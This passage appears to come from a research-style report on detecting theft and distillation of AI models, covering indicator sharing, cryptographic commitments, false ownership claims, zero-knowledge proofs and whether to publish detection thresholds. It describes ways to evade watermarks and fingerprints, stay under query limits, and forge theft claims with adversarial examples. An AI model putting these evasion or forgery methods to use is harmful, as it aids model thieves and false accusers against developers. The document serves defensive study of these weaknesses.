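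Even the reported number of distillation exchanges depends on undisclosed detection settings. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, was careful to tell a US Senate committee that the 16 million exchanges were ones Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". A stricter classifier would have produced a smaller number. If a proxy network mixes distillation with ordinary customers' requests, the total may include some of those requests, and readers can't tell how many without knowing how Anthropic separated them.

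The agencies' advisory leaves some accusations unexplained, which raises doubts that the agencies could probably settle. The advisory says DeepSeek copied from several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those it names include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or they may have got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs. Neither entry cites records that would clear this up.

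A company could answer some of these doubts without weakening its detector, because evidence about who ran a campaign is separate from the rules that flagged it. Anthropic did this to some extent when it described the metadata that matched Moonshot's staff. The next campaign's organisers will be more careful with their metadata after reading such details, but they can't use them to calculate how many queries an account may send before Anthropic bans it.

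### Sharing indicators in private

As a compromise, the companies share some information only with each other and with governments. Anthropic said in February that it was giving "technical indicators" to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also told the Frontier Model Forum about the July campaign. The agencies recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

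An indicator is a specific trace of a campaign, such as a network address or a payment method. Suppose a distiller splits its traffic evenly among ten providers so that none sees enough to act. If one provider links a group of accounts to a single payment method and shares that indicator, the other nine can search for it. No provider has to reveal a threshold or a classifier, and the one that found the accounts doesn't have to explain how.

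Indicators are also safer to share than detector settings. If a list of suspicious addresses leaks, the distiller abandons those addresses, much as it would after a ban. The companies lose some warning time, but their detectors work as well as before. A leaked classifier would help every distiller evade detection until the company replaced it.

Distillers often spread their traffic across providers, so there is good reason to expect that sharing indicators between companies helps. Nobody has published figures on how much. OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but not how many it found through another company's indicators.

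Sharing indicators does not help people outside the group, and it can make a mistake worse. If one company wrongly flags a small business that sends unusual queries, the others may block it too. The business would probably not know that an indicator existed or which company supplied it. A sensible precaution is for each company to treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, and to ban an account only on evidence from its own service.

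## Proving theft to a third party without giving the detector away

To get a court to stop the use of a copied model, a company has to show someone outside the company why its test result indicates theft. An accusation like those AI companies published in 2026 is not enough. Disclosing the test's probes, classifier and threshold would let the accused, and anyone else who reads the case file, alter a copy to evade detection. But if the company keeps the test secret, nobody else can check whether it tuned the test to flag an innocent rival.

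Suppose Alder sells a model that identifies ten plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Before release, Alder trained the model to give a planted answer, chosen at random, for each of 50 secret pictures. Birch later launches a similar app, which Alder suspects is a copy. Alder sends the app ten of the secret pictures and will call it stolen if it gives the planted answer for at least five. An unrelated model would give each planted answer about one time in ten, so it would give at least five 0.16% of the time. Birch's app gives eight planted answers. Alder expects to test a third firm, Cedar, next year, so it wants the pictures to stay useful.

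Birch can reasonably reply that a dishonest Alder could have sent the app ten odd pictures, written down its answers and presented them as the planted ones, and all ten would match.

### Fixing the test in advance

Alder can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment. Before releasing its model, it runs the pictures, the planted answers, the threshold and a long random number through a one-way hash function, and publishes the resulting short string with a timestamp. The string doesn't reveal the pictures, and the random number stops anyone from testing guesses about them. When Alder shows the contents to a judge, the judge can recompute the string. Changing one pixel, or moving the threshold from five to four, would give a different string. If the timestamp is older than Birch's app, Alder can't have chosen the pictures by looking at the app's answers.

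The commitment also has to fix which pictures Alder will use, and in what order. An innocent model would match about 5 of the 50 by chance. Otherwise, a dishonest Alder could test all 50 and reach the threshold by showing the judge those five and five others.

Alder could also publish many commitments and open only one for which the suspect model happens to reach the threshold. With 1,000 independent sets of ten pictures, an innocent model has about an 80% chance of reaching the threshold on at least one. A public register that allows one commitment per model would prevent this.

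### False claims that survive a commitment

An accuser can rig even a properly timestamped test. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that an accuser can prepare evidence against models that don't exist yet. The attack uses adversarial examples, which often fool models other than the one they were made for. The accuser trains a few models independently, then alters ordinary photographs slightly until these models all make the mistakes the accuser wants. A model that a competitor later trains on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes, and so appear to be copied from the accuser's.

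Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 verification schemes, found that all were vulnerable to this attack in principle, and tried it on six. They compared several ways for a judge to set the threshold. The mixed threshold is the average score of known copies and known innocent models. The strict threshold is the lowest score among known copies. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 when the accuser and the innocent suspect used different model designs and separate training data. Scores are the percentage of test images that gave the expected answer, except for dataset inference, which has its own scale.

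| Evidence the scheme uses | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images with wrong labels | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE: marked images tied to features of ordinary ones | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Images with a mark hidden by a trained encoder | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN: wrong answers given to a few customer queries | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial images meant to fool only copies | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
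| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

The false claims passed the mixed threshold in every experiment. Liu and colleagues write that the strict threshold stopped these claims only for the hidden-mark scheme, but by their own figures it also stopped them for DAWN in this test. A strict threshold also makes real theft easier to hide, because a thief needs to alter a stolen copy only slightly for it to fall below the threshold.

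The attack takes little compute. Making the images took 9 to 19 minutes on one GPU, plus the time to train the extra models. The accuser's model doesn't have to be good, either. Under the mixed threshold, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy. Liu and colleagues also falsely claimed the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which gave the expected answer for about 68% of their test images. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against three fingerprinting methods. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did.

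The most practical remedy is for the judge to run the accuser's test on models known to be innocent, and to reject the claim if the test flags them as stolen too. An accuser could bring repeated cases to learn how those reference models behave, then craft evidence that does not flag them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. The remedy also depends on the timestamp, because without one the accuser can query the suspect model first and craft images that fool only that model. Liu and colleagues knew of no model whose owner had timestamped it.

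Alternatively, the judge can choose the probes, as in *iSeal*. With a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is a dispute, but with a watermark the judge has to take part before every release, because the owner must train the mark into the model. Letting the judge choose doesn't work for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand, or for DAWN, where the probes come from customers' queries.

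An honest developer can also train a model to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this lowered the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still exceed the 29% mixed threshold in the first row of the table. It also reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. It seems unfair to make innocent developers accept these drawbacks to protect themselves against false accusations.

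### An official institute

Li and colleagues, who designed MOVE, propose that a public body run the white-box test. Every company would register its commercial models with that body by filing a hash of each model's files. In a dispute, the body's staff would require the accused company to hand over the files that match its registered hash, then run the test themselves.

In the invented case, Alder gives the institute its pictures (or, with MOVE, its restyled images and meta-classifier), and Birch gives the institute its model's weights. Alder never sees Birch's model, and Birch learns only the verdict, so Alder's detection method will still work on Cedar next year. But both companies have to trust the institute's staff with their most valuable secrets, and a break-in there could expose many companies' detectors at once.

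A hash shows which file Birch registered, but not which model its app runs. Birch could register a legitimate model and serve the stolen one, so the staff would also have to query the app and check that its answers match the file's.

The choice of hash function also matters. Li and colleagues give MD5 as an example, but cryptographers have been able to make two different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004. A company could in principle prepare two such files, run one and hand over the other. A newer function such as SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

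The larger difficulty is that the institute would need legal power over every company that sells models, including foreign ones. Li and colleagues describe it as still to be established. They suggest using the black-box test as a first inspection, before anyone asks for the weights, but Birch would see some of the probes during that inspection.

### An authority that holds the key

A third party that cannot demand the suspect model's weights can still query the app. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the owner gives a trusted authority the secret test inputs and a key, and the authority tests the suspect model through its ordinary interface.

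The TOPMark method hides the mark in the probabilities of the less likely answers. Suppose Birch's app gives a picture a 90% probability of showing rust, 4% mildew, 3% blight, 2% scab and 1% mosaic. The authority ignores rust and uses the key to split the others into two groups, such as mildew and scab in the first and blight and mosaic in the second. The first group averages 3% and the second 2%, so the picture carries a 0. If the second average were higher, the picture would carry a 1. Alder trained its model to produce a particular bit for each secret picture, and a copy should reproduce most of those bits.

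This rule makes forgery harder because it has no trained parts. A dishonest accuser could train a meta-classifier to label a chosen rival's model as stolen, but TOPMark computes the groups from a hash of the owner's name, the model's name and the key. Alder could still forge a match if it chose the pictures and their bits after querying Birch's app, because it could write down whichever bits the app produced. The authority should therefore accept only pictures, bits and keys that Alder committed to before querying the app.

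Hu and colleagues report that TOPMark recognised 99.5% of altered copies on average, at a false positive rate of 5%. That rate allows one false accusation for every 20 unmarked models tested, which is too many for a court. They measured it on 20 unmarked models, which are too few to establish a much lower rate.

The authority learns Alder's pictures and key, but nobody's weights. Birch's engineers see the pictures that the authority sends, so Alder can't reuse them, as with the secret prompts for language models. Alder can still use the key and the remaining pictures against Cedar. But if the authority leaks them, Alder can't change the mark in copies that thieves already have.

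*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a similar escrow, in which owners deposit private fingerprints and the third party compares them in a secure environment. It also proposes an option that needs no third party, in which the owner publishes a perceptual hash of the fingerprint. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash changes only slightly when the fingerprint changes slightly, so outsiders can estimate how similar two models are. A thief who can compute the same hash for the copy could compare it with the published one to judge how much further to alter the copy.

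### Evidence in instalments

Alder can avoid trusting anyone with the whole set by revealing a few pictures at a time. But the revealed pictures might help Birch work out the rest. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) prevents this with a chain of hashes.

Alder starts with a master key and hashes it to get codes 49 and 50. Code 48 is a hash of codes 49 and 50, code 47 is a hash of codes 48 and 49, and so on down to code 1. Public rules turn each code into a picture and a planted answer. Alder trains its model on all 50 pairs.

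In the case against Birch, Alder reveals codes 1 to 10. The judge checks that each of the first eight is the hash of the next two, confirms that the pictures and answers follow from the codes, and sends the pictures to Birch's app. Anyone who has two consecutive codes can compute all the earlier ones, but computing code 11 from the revealed codes would require reversing the hash. Code 1 depends on every later code, so Alder could also publish it before release as a commitment to the whole chain.

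Li and Wang move forward by one code at each new proof, so the second proof would use codes 2 to 11. They calculate that the scheme withstands at least *N* − *K* leaks, where *N* is the number of codes and *K* is the number shown each time, which gives 40 for Alder. That figure makes sense against an impostor who copies Alder's evidence and claims to be the owner, since Alder can always reveal one more code. It is too optimistic against a thief who removes the marks. If Cedar obtains the first ten pictures and trains its copy to answer them normally, nine of the ten pictures in Alder's second proof will fail. Alder would need ten new pictures for each proof, so its 50 pictures would last for five proofs.

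Nobody has to keep a secret for Alder, and any observer can repeat the judge's checks. But the rule that turns codes into pictures is public, so a thief can generate thousands of similar pictures. Li and Wang tested a thief who trained a copy to put all such pictures in one class. In many cases, the planted answers then survived no more often than chance would predict. The retraining also damaged the copy, but a thief could serve customers with an undamaged copy and use the retrained one only to filter out pictures it put in that class. Alder's thief would then lose about one disease in ten. More complicated pictures resisted this attack considerably better.

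The scheme may also allow false claims. To make the marks last, Li and Wang alter the pictures slightly after generating them, and the judge accepts any picture close enough to the one the code prescribes. A dishonest accuser might use this tolerance to add the kind of adversarial changes that Liu and colleagues used. Li and Wang didn't test this attack.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Alder wouldn't have to reveal any pictures. Such a proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) applied zero-knowledge proofs to a watermark in a network's internal activity.

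The suspect model's weights and the permitted error rate are public. The owner keeps secret the trigger images, the 32-bit signature and the projection matrix (a table of numbers that turns the network's activity into bits). To extract the signature, the owner runs the model on the triggers up to the marked layer, averages the activity and multiplies the result by the matrix. The owner then proves that this computation gives the signature within the permitted error rate. Anyone with the verification key can check the proof, which is about 127 bytes long.

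In the dispute, a court would first have to make Birch disclose its weights to whoever checks the proof. Birch would learn that Alder's test had succeeded, but not how to defeat it, so Alder could still use all its secrets to test Cedar. The checkers wouldn't have to trust Alder's arithmetic, but because ZKROWNN needs a trusted setup, they would have to trust whoever generated the proof system's keys.

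They would also have to trust Alder not to rig the matrix, because ZKROWNN assumes that the owner follows the protocol, and its published calculation doesn't check where the matrix came from. Suppose Birch copied nothing, but a dishonest Alder runs any trigger through Birch's model and gets an average activity *μ*, a list of numbers. For each 1 in its signature, Alder sets a column of the matrix to *μ*, and for each 0 it uses −*μ*. Multiplying *μ* by these columns gives a positive number for every 1 and a negative number for every 0, so the result matches the signature exactly and the proof is valid. To prevent this, Alder must commit to the matrix, the triggers and the signature before Birch's model exists, and the proof must show that it used the committed values.

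*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) includes such a commitment for text watermarks. The owner publishes a hash of the watermark key at the start and later proves how many words in a given text are green under that key. Anyone can compute the score from that count. A court can therefore check the result without receiving the key, so the key could not leak from the court. The owner has to plan for this before generating any text, because *PVMark* replaces the usual way of choosing green words with one that is easier to prove.

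| What the owner proves | Setup and proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| A mark in a small CIFAR-10 network | 44 seconds | 1 millisecond |
| A mark in a small network that reads digits | 114 seconds | 29 milliseconds |
| The green words in 2,000 tokens | About 30 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| The SynthID-Text score of 2,000 tokens | About 175 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

The first two rows are from ZKROWNN, and the others are from PVMark. ZKROWNN's digit-reading network has only about 670,000 weights, and the proof covers only its first hidden layer. A proof about the internals of a modern language model would be much larger. PVMark needs no more computation for a larger model, because it checks only the text.

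*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets someone other than the provider run the watermark test without seeing the key. It is meant for organisations that want to check their own documents for AI-generated text, but an accused developer could use it to check an accuser's result. The provider first publishes a signed record that fixes the public half of the key, the statistical test and the significance level. The tester sends each word and its context in disguised form. The provider's server evaluates them without being able to read them, and proves that it used the key that matches the record. The tester then removes the disguise, counts the green words and calculates the p-value.

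The server can refuse to answer, but the tester's checks would catch a false answer. Anyone who later receives the text, the exchange and the signed record can confirm the result without the provider's help. At a significance level of 10^-5, VOW wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts, where about ten would be expected. At the same level, it detected 99.4% of marked texts 200 tokens long. Paraphrasing substantially weakened the mark.

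VOW protects the key but reveals the colour of every word that a tester submits. Luan and colleagues show that someone can use this feedback to assemble text that passes as watermarked. A thief posing as a tester could also use it to learn which words are green and avoid them, so a provider worried about theft would have to limit who can run tests and how often. PVMark reveals less because the owner chooses which texts to provide proofs for, but those texts are public.

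A proof that a model failed a theft test is evidence of theft only if the test is sound. Alder could commit to Liu-style adversarial images and truthfully prove that Birch's model matches them, even if Birch stole nothing. Liu and colleagues considered requiring the accuser to prove that the images were made properly. For a watermark, such a proof can't cover how the accuser first chose the images. For a fingerprint, it would have to cover the model's whole training, which they say would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

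As a less demanding safeguard, the judge could also require Alder to prove that the same committed pictures do not identify 20 innocent reference models as copies. This would reveal none of the pictures. If all 20 models had the same design, it would take about four minutes at ZKROWNN's speed for the small CIFAR-10 network.

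## Whether publishing a detection method helps attackers or defenders more

Even an owner who can prove theft without revealing the probes has to decide how much of the method to publish. Publishing gives thieves something to study, but it also lets outsiders find and report weaknesses before a thief uses them. Security engineers have long held, mostly from experience, that this outside help outweighs the risk. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) built a game-theoretic model of this argument and proved it under conditions that fit some parts of a theft detector much better than others.

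### A race to find the flaw

In the model, people choose which system to examine for flaws. Well-meaning examiners report a flaw so that the owner can fix it, while malicious ones exploit it or sell it. Only the first person to find the flaw gains anything. If *n* people examine the same system, the chance that person *i* gets there first is

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / (*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)),

where *s* is a person's skill and *w* gives more weight to higher skill. Someone with weight 3 beats a rival with weight 1 three times out of four.

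Examiners of a closed system first have to work out how it operates and may risk a lawsuit, while examiners of an open system face neither obstacle. Malicious examiners also tend to gain more from a flaw through extortion than well-meaning ones gain from a bounty or a good reputation. Park and Park give both groups the same range of skills, so the result doesn't depend on attackers being more skilled.

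The simplest version has two equally skilled examiners, one open system and one closed one. Suppose each examiner has a 20% chance of being malicious. A flaw is worth 10 to a malicious examiner and 3 to a well-meaning one, and the closed system costs 2 to examine. Suppose malicious examiners choose the closed system and well-meaning ones choose the open system. An examiner who picks the closed system then meets a rival there 20% of the time and beats them half the time, so the examiner wins 90% of the time. An examiner who picks the open system meets a rival 80% of the time and wins 60% of the time.

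| Examiner | Expected gain from the open system | Expected gain from the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| Malicious | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

This is an equilibrium because neither kind of examiner would gain by switching. There is a 36% chance that a malicious examiner finds the closed system's flaw, and no chance that a well-meaning one does. There is a 96% chance that a well-meaning examiner finds the open system's flaw, and no chance that a malicious one does.

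In the model itself, skills vary and the two groups mix more, but the cost of examination still deters more well-meaning examiners than malicious ones. Park and Park prove that someone who finds the closed system's flaw is more likely to be malicious than someone who finds the open system's. The proof requires the flaw to be worth at least twice the cost of examination to a malicious examiner. If the cost in the example rose from 2 to 6, a malicious examiner would gain at most 4 from the closed system and 5 from sharing the open one, so nobody would examine the closed system.

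Secrecy can therefore work in this model only if it makes examining the detector very expensive compared with what the attacker stands to gain. It probably doesn't for most theft detectors. Someone with the right models and data could rebuild Holmes within hours, for far less than a commercially valuable model is worth.

### How many examiners it takes

Park and Park extend the result to many systems and a large, uncertain number of examiners who value flaws differently. With enough examiners, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one, even after counting the cases where nobody finds anything. They also calculate how many examiners this takes when one in five is malicious and there is one system of each kind. The table gives upper limits on that number. A malicious examiner's average reward is 2.

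| Average reward of a well-meaning examiner | Cheap to examine, similar skills | Middle case | Expensive to examine, very unequal skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 16 | 63 |
| 1.75 | 11 | 26 | 250 |
| 1.9 | 15 | 54 | 4,303 |

The numbers rise steeply towards the bottom of the table because the two groups there are almost equally motivated, so the effort of examination deters both about equally.

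Few people may test published theft detectors. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers that introduce ways of stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers, and describe the rest as scattered. Several of the attack configurations they identified had no studies, and a quarter had only one or two. Probably even fewer people test detectors than study these attacks, and they have many detectors to choose from.

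If no well-meaning person examines a published detector, publication only saves the thief some work. By Park and Park's formula, the chance that nobody examines a detector is less than 1% if it attracts five examiners on average, and about 37% if it attracts one. Outsiders discovered that dataset inference produces false accusations, but nobody seems to have published an attack on DNNShield.

The model also assumes that at least some well-meaning examiners can study an open system for free. Park and Park acknowledge that their result for very large numbers of examiners may not hold if everyone has to pay even a little, although they expect it to hold for realistic numbers. Testing a theft detector costs money because the examiner has to train copies, alter them and run the detector on them.

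### Whether anyone can repair the flaw

When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw in a detection method, the owner benefits mainly by repairing it, but Park and Park leave out what happens after discovery. A query monitor is easy to repair because it runs on the provider's own servers. Tests that need no planted mark, such as TrFP and LLMPrint, can also be repaired. But the owner can't replace a mark in stolen copies, so if researchers publish a way to remove it, every thief who has a copy can use that method.

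Even then, publication has some value, because the owner learns not to rely on the mark in court and designers of later marks can avoid the weakness. But it harms the owner of the current model and mostly benefits other people and future models.

Park and Park mention that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, so a backlog is growing. They argue that this would strengthen their result, since well-meaning examiners get discouraged when nobody acts on their reports. They may be right about who finds a flaw first, but if the flaw stays unfixed after someone publishes it, the finder's good intentions matter much less.

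A detection threshold doesn't fit this model of disclosure. Suppose a monitor blocks accounts at 600 suspicious queries a day, and a well-meaning researcher discovers the number. The researcher has no flaw to report, because the monitor is working as intended. If the owner changes the number, the new one will be just as useful to a thief who learns it. Outsiders can still find faults in how an owner sets a threshold, for example that it leads to false accusations. To do that, they need the rule for setting it and the error rates, but not necessarily the current number.

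### The case for hiding a sound design

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) questions an assumption behind Kerckhoffs's principle, that if a workable attack exists, the attacker will think of it. Cryptographers still assume this, although they stopped assuming long ago that attackers have unlimited computing power. Pavlovic proposes measuring how hard an attack is to think of by its "logical complexity", roughly the number of steps it takes to derive the attack from a description of the system. A system would be logically secure if every attack on it were hard to derive, even for someone who had the code.

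By this measure, publication helps attackers much more against some detectors than against others. The MOVE paper shows readers an easy way to evade its black-box test, whereas the attempts in the TrFP paper to evade its test without the private probes failed. But Pavlovic gives no practical way to calculate the complexity of attacking a real system, so an owner can't use this measure to decide what is safe to publish. What is safe to publish also depends on who is attacking, and the AI tools that Park and Park describe have made finding flaws easier for many more people.

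Pavlovic's main practical example is the copy protection on DVDs. Every disc had to carry its own decryption key, so the designers could only hide it. Whenever someone found it, the industry changed the protection or sued the people distributing the copying software. Pavlovic concludes that obscurity works only for a time and has to be renewed. A provider could likewise change its query monitor regularly, perhaps every week.

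Pavlovic also argues that an attacker needs only one gap to get into a fortress, while the defenders have to guard the whole wall. Once the attacker is inside, though, the defenders need only one sign to recognise the intruder, who has to hide them all. A distiller is in the intruder's position because it has to send queries that the provider can see. Publishing the full list of warning signs would show the distiller what to hide. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related defence, in which the owner hides how important some features are. An attacker who learns to fool the classifier then doesn't know everything about normal behaviour, and is easier to detect afterwards.

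Even strong supporters of openness accept that secrecy may help defenders. Sunoo Park, who co-wrote the game-theoretic model, also co-wrote *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025). Hall, Mundahl and Park grant that if an owner builds in the best available protection and then keeps the design private, attackers may well find it harder to break. They object to relying on secrecy because it gives owners a false sense of security, and because decades of experience suggest that designs get worse when outsiders can't criticise them.

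The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned that open source code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Many theft detectors get neither scrutiny nor prompt fixes, which weakens the case for publishing them but doesn't make an untested private detector more reliable.

### Drawing the threshold at random

An owner can draw the threshold at random and publish only the range, rather than publish a fixed threshold or hope that nobody discovers it.

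Suppose a provider draws a separate limit for each account, anywhere between 200 and 1,000 suspicious queries, with every number equally likely. Attackers know the range but not their own limit. If a caught attacker gets nothing, planning to send *x* queries brings in an average of

*x* × (1,000 − *x*) / 800.

This is highest at 500 queries. The table compares it with a fixed limit of 600, the average of the random limits.

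| | Fixed limit of 600, known to all | Random limit, only the range known |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's best choice | Just under 600 | 500 |
| Chance that the provider catches the attacker | 0% | 37.5% |
| Attacker's average gain | Almost 600 | 312.5 |
| Chance that the provider flags an honest user who sends 400 | 0% | 25% |

Randomising cuts the attacker's gain by almost half, but an honest user who was safe before now has a one-in-four chance of trouble.

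Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, studied this trade-off with data from a real network intrusion detection system. In their model, an attacker chooses how strong an attack to make, gains more from stronger attacks if undetected, and receives a fixed penalty if detected. If there is a single known threshold, the attacker raises the attack's strength right up to it. Across 34 sets of detection data, randomising over several thresholds reduced the defender's losses by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold. In the cases they describe in detail, the attacker responded with attacks less than half as strong.

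Those savings apply when the defender publishes the odds. When the defender kept the odds private and both sides chose at the same time, the savings were only 0.5% to 14%. Publishing the odds helps because the attacker can see that a strong attack isn't worthwhile and settles for a weaker one. In this model, the defender does best by publishing the whole method, including how it draws the threshold, and keeping secret only which threshold was drawn.

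Randomising the threshold weakens attacks but causes many false alarms. On one detector, the best strategy used, 13.5% of the time, a threshold that flags almost 80% of innocent events. Lisý and colleagues count each false alarm against the defender, who has to check it. When an AI company automatically bans accounts, much of that burden falls on its customers instead, so the company might underestimate the harm randomising does.

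### When a caught attacker keeps the answers

The 600-query example also unrealistically assumes that a caught attacker gets nothing. A distiller banned after 500 queries still has 500 answers. In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, attackers keep what they gained and lose only the chance to continue, like the maker of a malicious app who earns money until the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues still find that the defender should randomise, but how much this helps depends on how much the attacker loses by being detected.

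Randomising the limit does little against distillers who can replace their accounts cheaply. If a new account costs a distiller as much as 100 answers are worth, the best plan is to stop at 900 queries unless the account hits the random limit first. This collects about 594 answers per account on average, almost exactly what the fixed limit allowed, while the honest user still faces the 25% risk.

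A random detection threshold would help against someone who alters a stolen model to pass a theft test, because a thief who fails the test may lose the whole model. But it would be hard to defend in court, since two suspects with identical scores could get opposite results. An owner could instead use a random threshold to choose which models to investigate and a fixed, published one to decide whom to accuse.

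The wider research on randomised classifiers doesn't settle how useful they are. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023) describes the findings as conflicting and proves that a random mixture of classifiers does better only under certain conditions. Sethi and colleagues argue that random mixtures still reveal too much to an attacker who can keep testing them.

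### What hidden rules cost honest users

Honest people also respond to rules, and they may respond badly if they have to guess what the rules are. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this with loan applications in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Applicants can make themselves look more creditworthy, for instance by changing how they use their credit cards, so a sensible bank raises its threshold for approval. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when it hides the rule minus its error rate when it publishes the rule.

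Hiding a cutoff can greatly increase a bank's lending errors, even when applicants guess it almost correctly. Suppose everyone with a score of 50 or more will repay, anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points, and the bank sets its cutoff at 60. If the bank publishes the cutoff, everyone from 50 to 59 raises their score to 60 and gets the loan, while nobody below 50 can reach it. If the bank hides the cutoff and applicants guess 58, those from 50 to 57 raise their scores only to 58, and those at 58 or 59 do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, although they would have repaid.

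Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes in this way is rejected under a hidden rule but would have been approved under a published one. These rejections can occasionally help the bank, if enough of those people would not have repaid.

They tested the effect on 20,222 real loan applications, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the bank's error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about four when they had seen 4,096. Poorly informed applicants fared much worse than the bank, which rejected about half of the qualified people it would have approved under a published rule. People with few connections on the lending site were particularly disadvantaged because they had fewer results to learn from.

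These figures don't apply directly to theft detection, because most customers of an AI company never try to satisfy its detector. But some have to, such as a business with unusually heavy traffic, which could spread out its requests or ask for an exemption if it knew the limit. For example, honest developers were able to change their software to comply with Anthropic's published rule about edited conversations.

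Hiding the rule can also harm the owner over time. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) found that withholding the current rule can make the decision-maker's results worse when people respond to a weighted average of past rules instead. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that disclosure often benefits the firm but not necessarily the people it judges.

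An owner can also reveal part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that this is sometimes the best choice, and gives the example of a lender that tells clients it doesn't consider collateral. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld study a decision-maker who announces a range of possible rules and privately chooses one. They assume that people act only if they can be sure of passing under every rule in the range. Results were generally most accurate with some ambiguity, rather than full disclosure or total secrecy, but ambiguity about the threshold alone had only a limited effect.

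For any given rule, a wider range of possible limits makes it harder for honest customers to be sure of passing. With a fixed limit of 600, a customer who sends 400 queries doesn't have to change anything. If the provider announces only that the limit is between 200 and 1,000, the same customer has to cut about half of those queries to be sure of passing.

### How researchers publish attacks and detectors

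Hall and colleagues describe the practices that computer security researchers have developed over decades for publishing weaknesses responsibly. In full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once, so attackers may act before the owner can. Most researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner privately and publish after a delay that leaves time for a fix. Papers that describe attacks were once controversial but are now common, and reviewers expect them to show that the attack works and also to explain the cause or suggest a remedy.

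Much of the research on theft detection already follows the last of these norms. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes and then offered advice for designers, and Liu and colleagues demonstrated false claims and proposed checks that a judge could use against them. Coordinated disclosure is harder because a researcher who breaks a published fingerprint can warn its inventors, but not the companies that use it, since they usually don't say so. A company that keeps its choice of method secret therefore gives up the chance of a private warning.

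Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small minority of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers explicitly stated the attacker's knowledge and abilities. They had to work out most of the rest from the experiments. Some papers described one kind of attacker and tested another. Owners will therefore find it hard to tell whether an attack would still work against a detector with private settings.

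An owner could get some of the benefits of openness without publishing everything by offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Park and Park count bounties as a form of openness because they lower the cost of examination. Their model gives well-meaning and malicious examiners the same costs, but an owner who vets researchers could lower the cost only for the well-meaning ones.

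In the two-examiner example, suppose the owner of the closed system lets well-meaning examiners in free, while malicious ones still have to pay 2. Well-meaning examiners then spread between the two systems until their chances are equal in both. A malicious examiner expects to gain 7.5 from the open system and 5.5 from the closed one, so all the malicious examiners choose the open one. The closed system is then safer, provided its owner can tell the two kinds of examiner apart and acts on what the well-meaning ones report.
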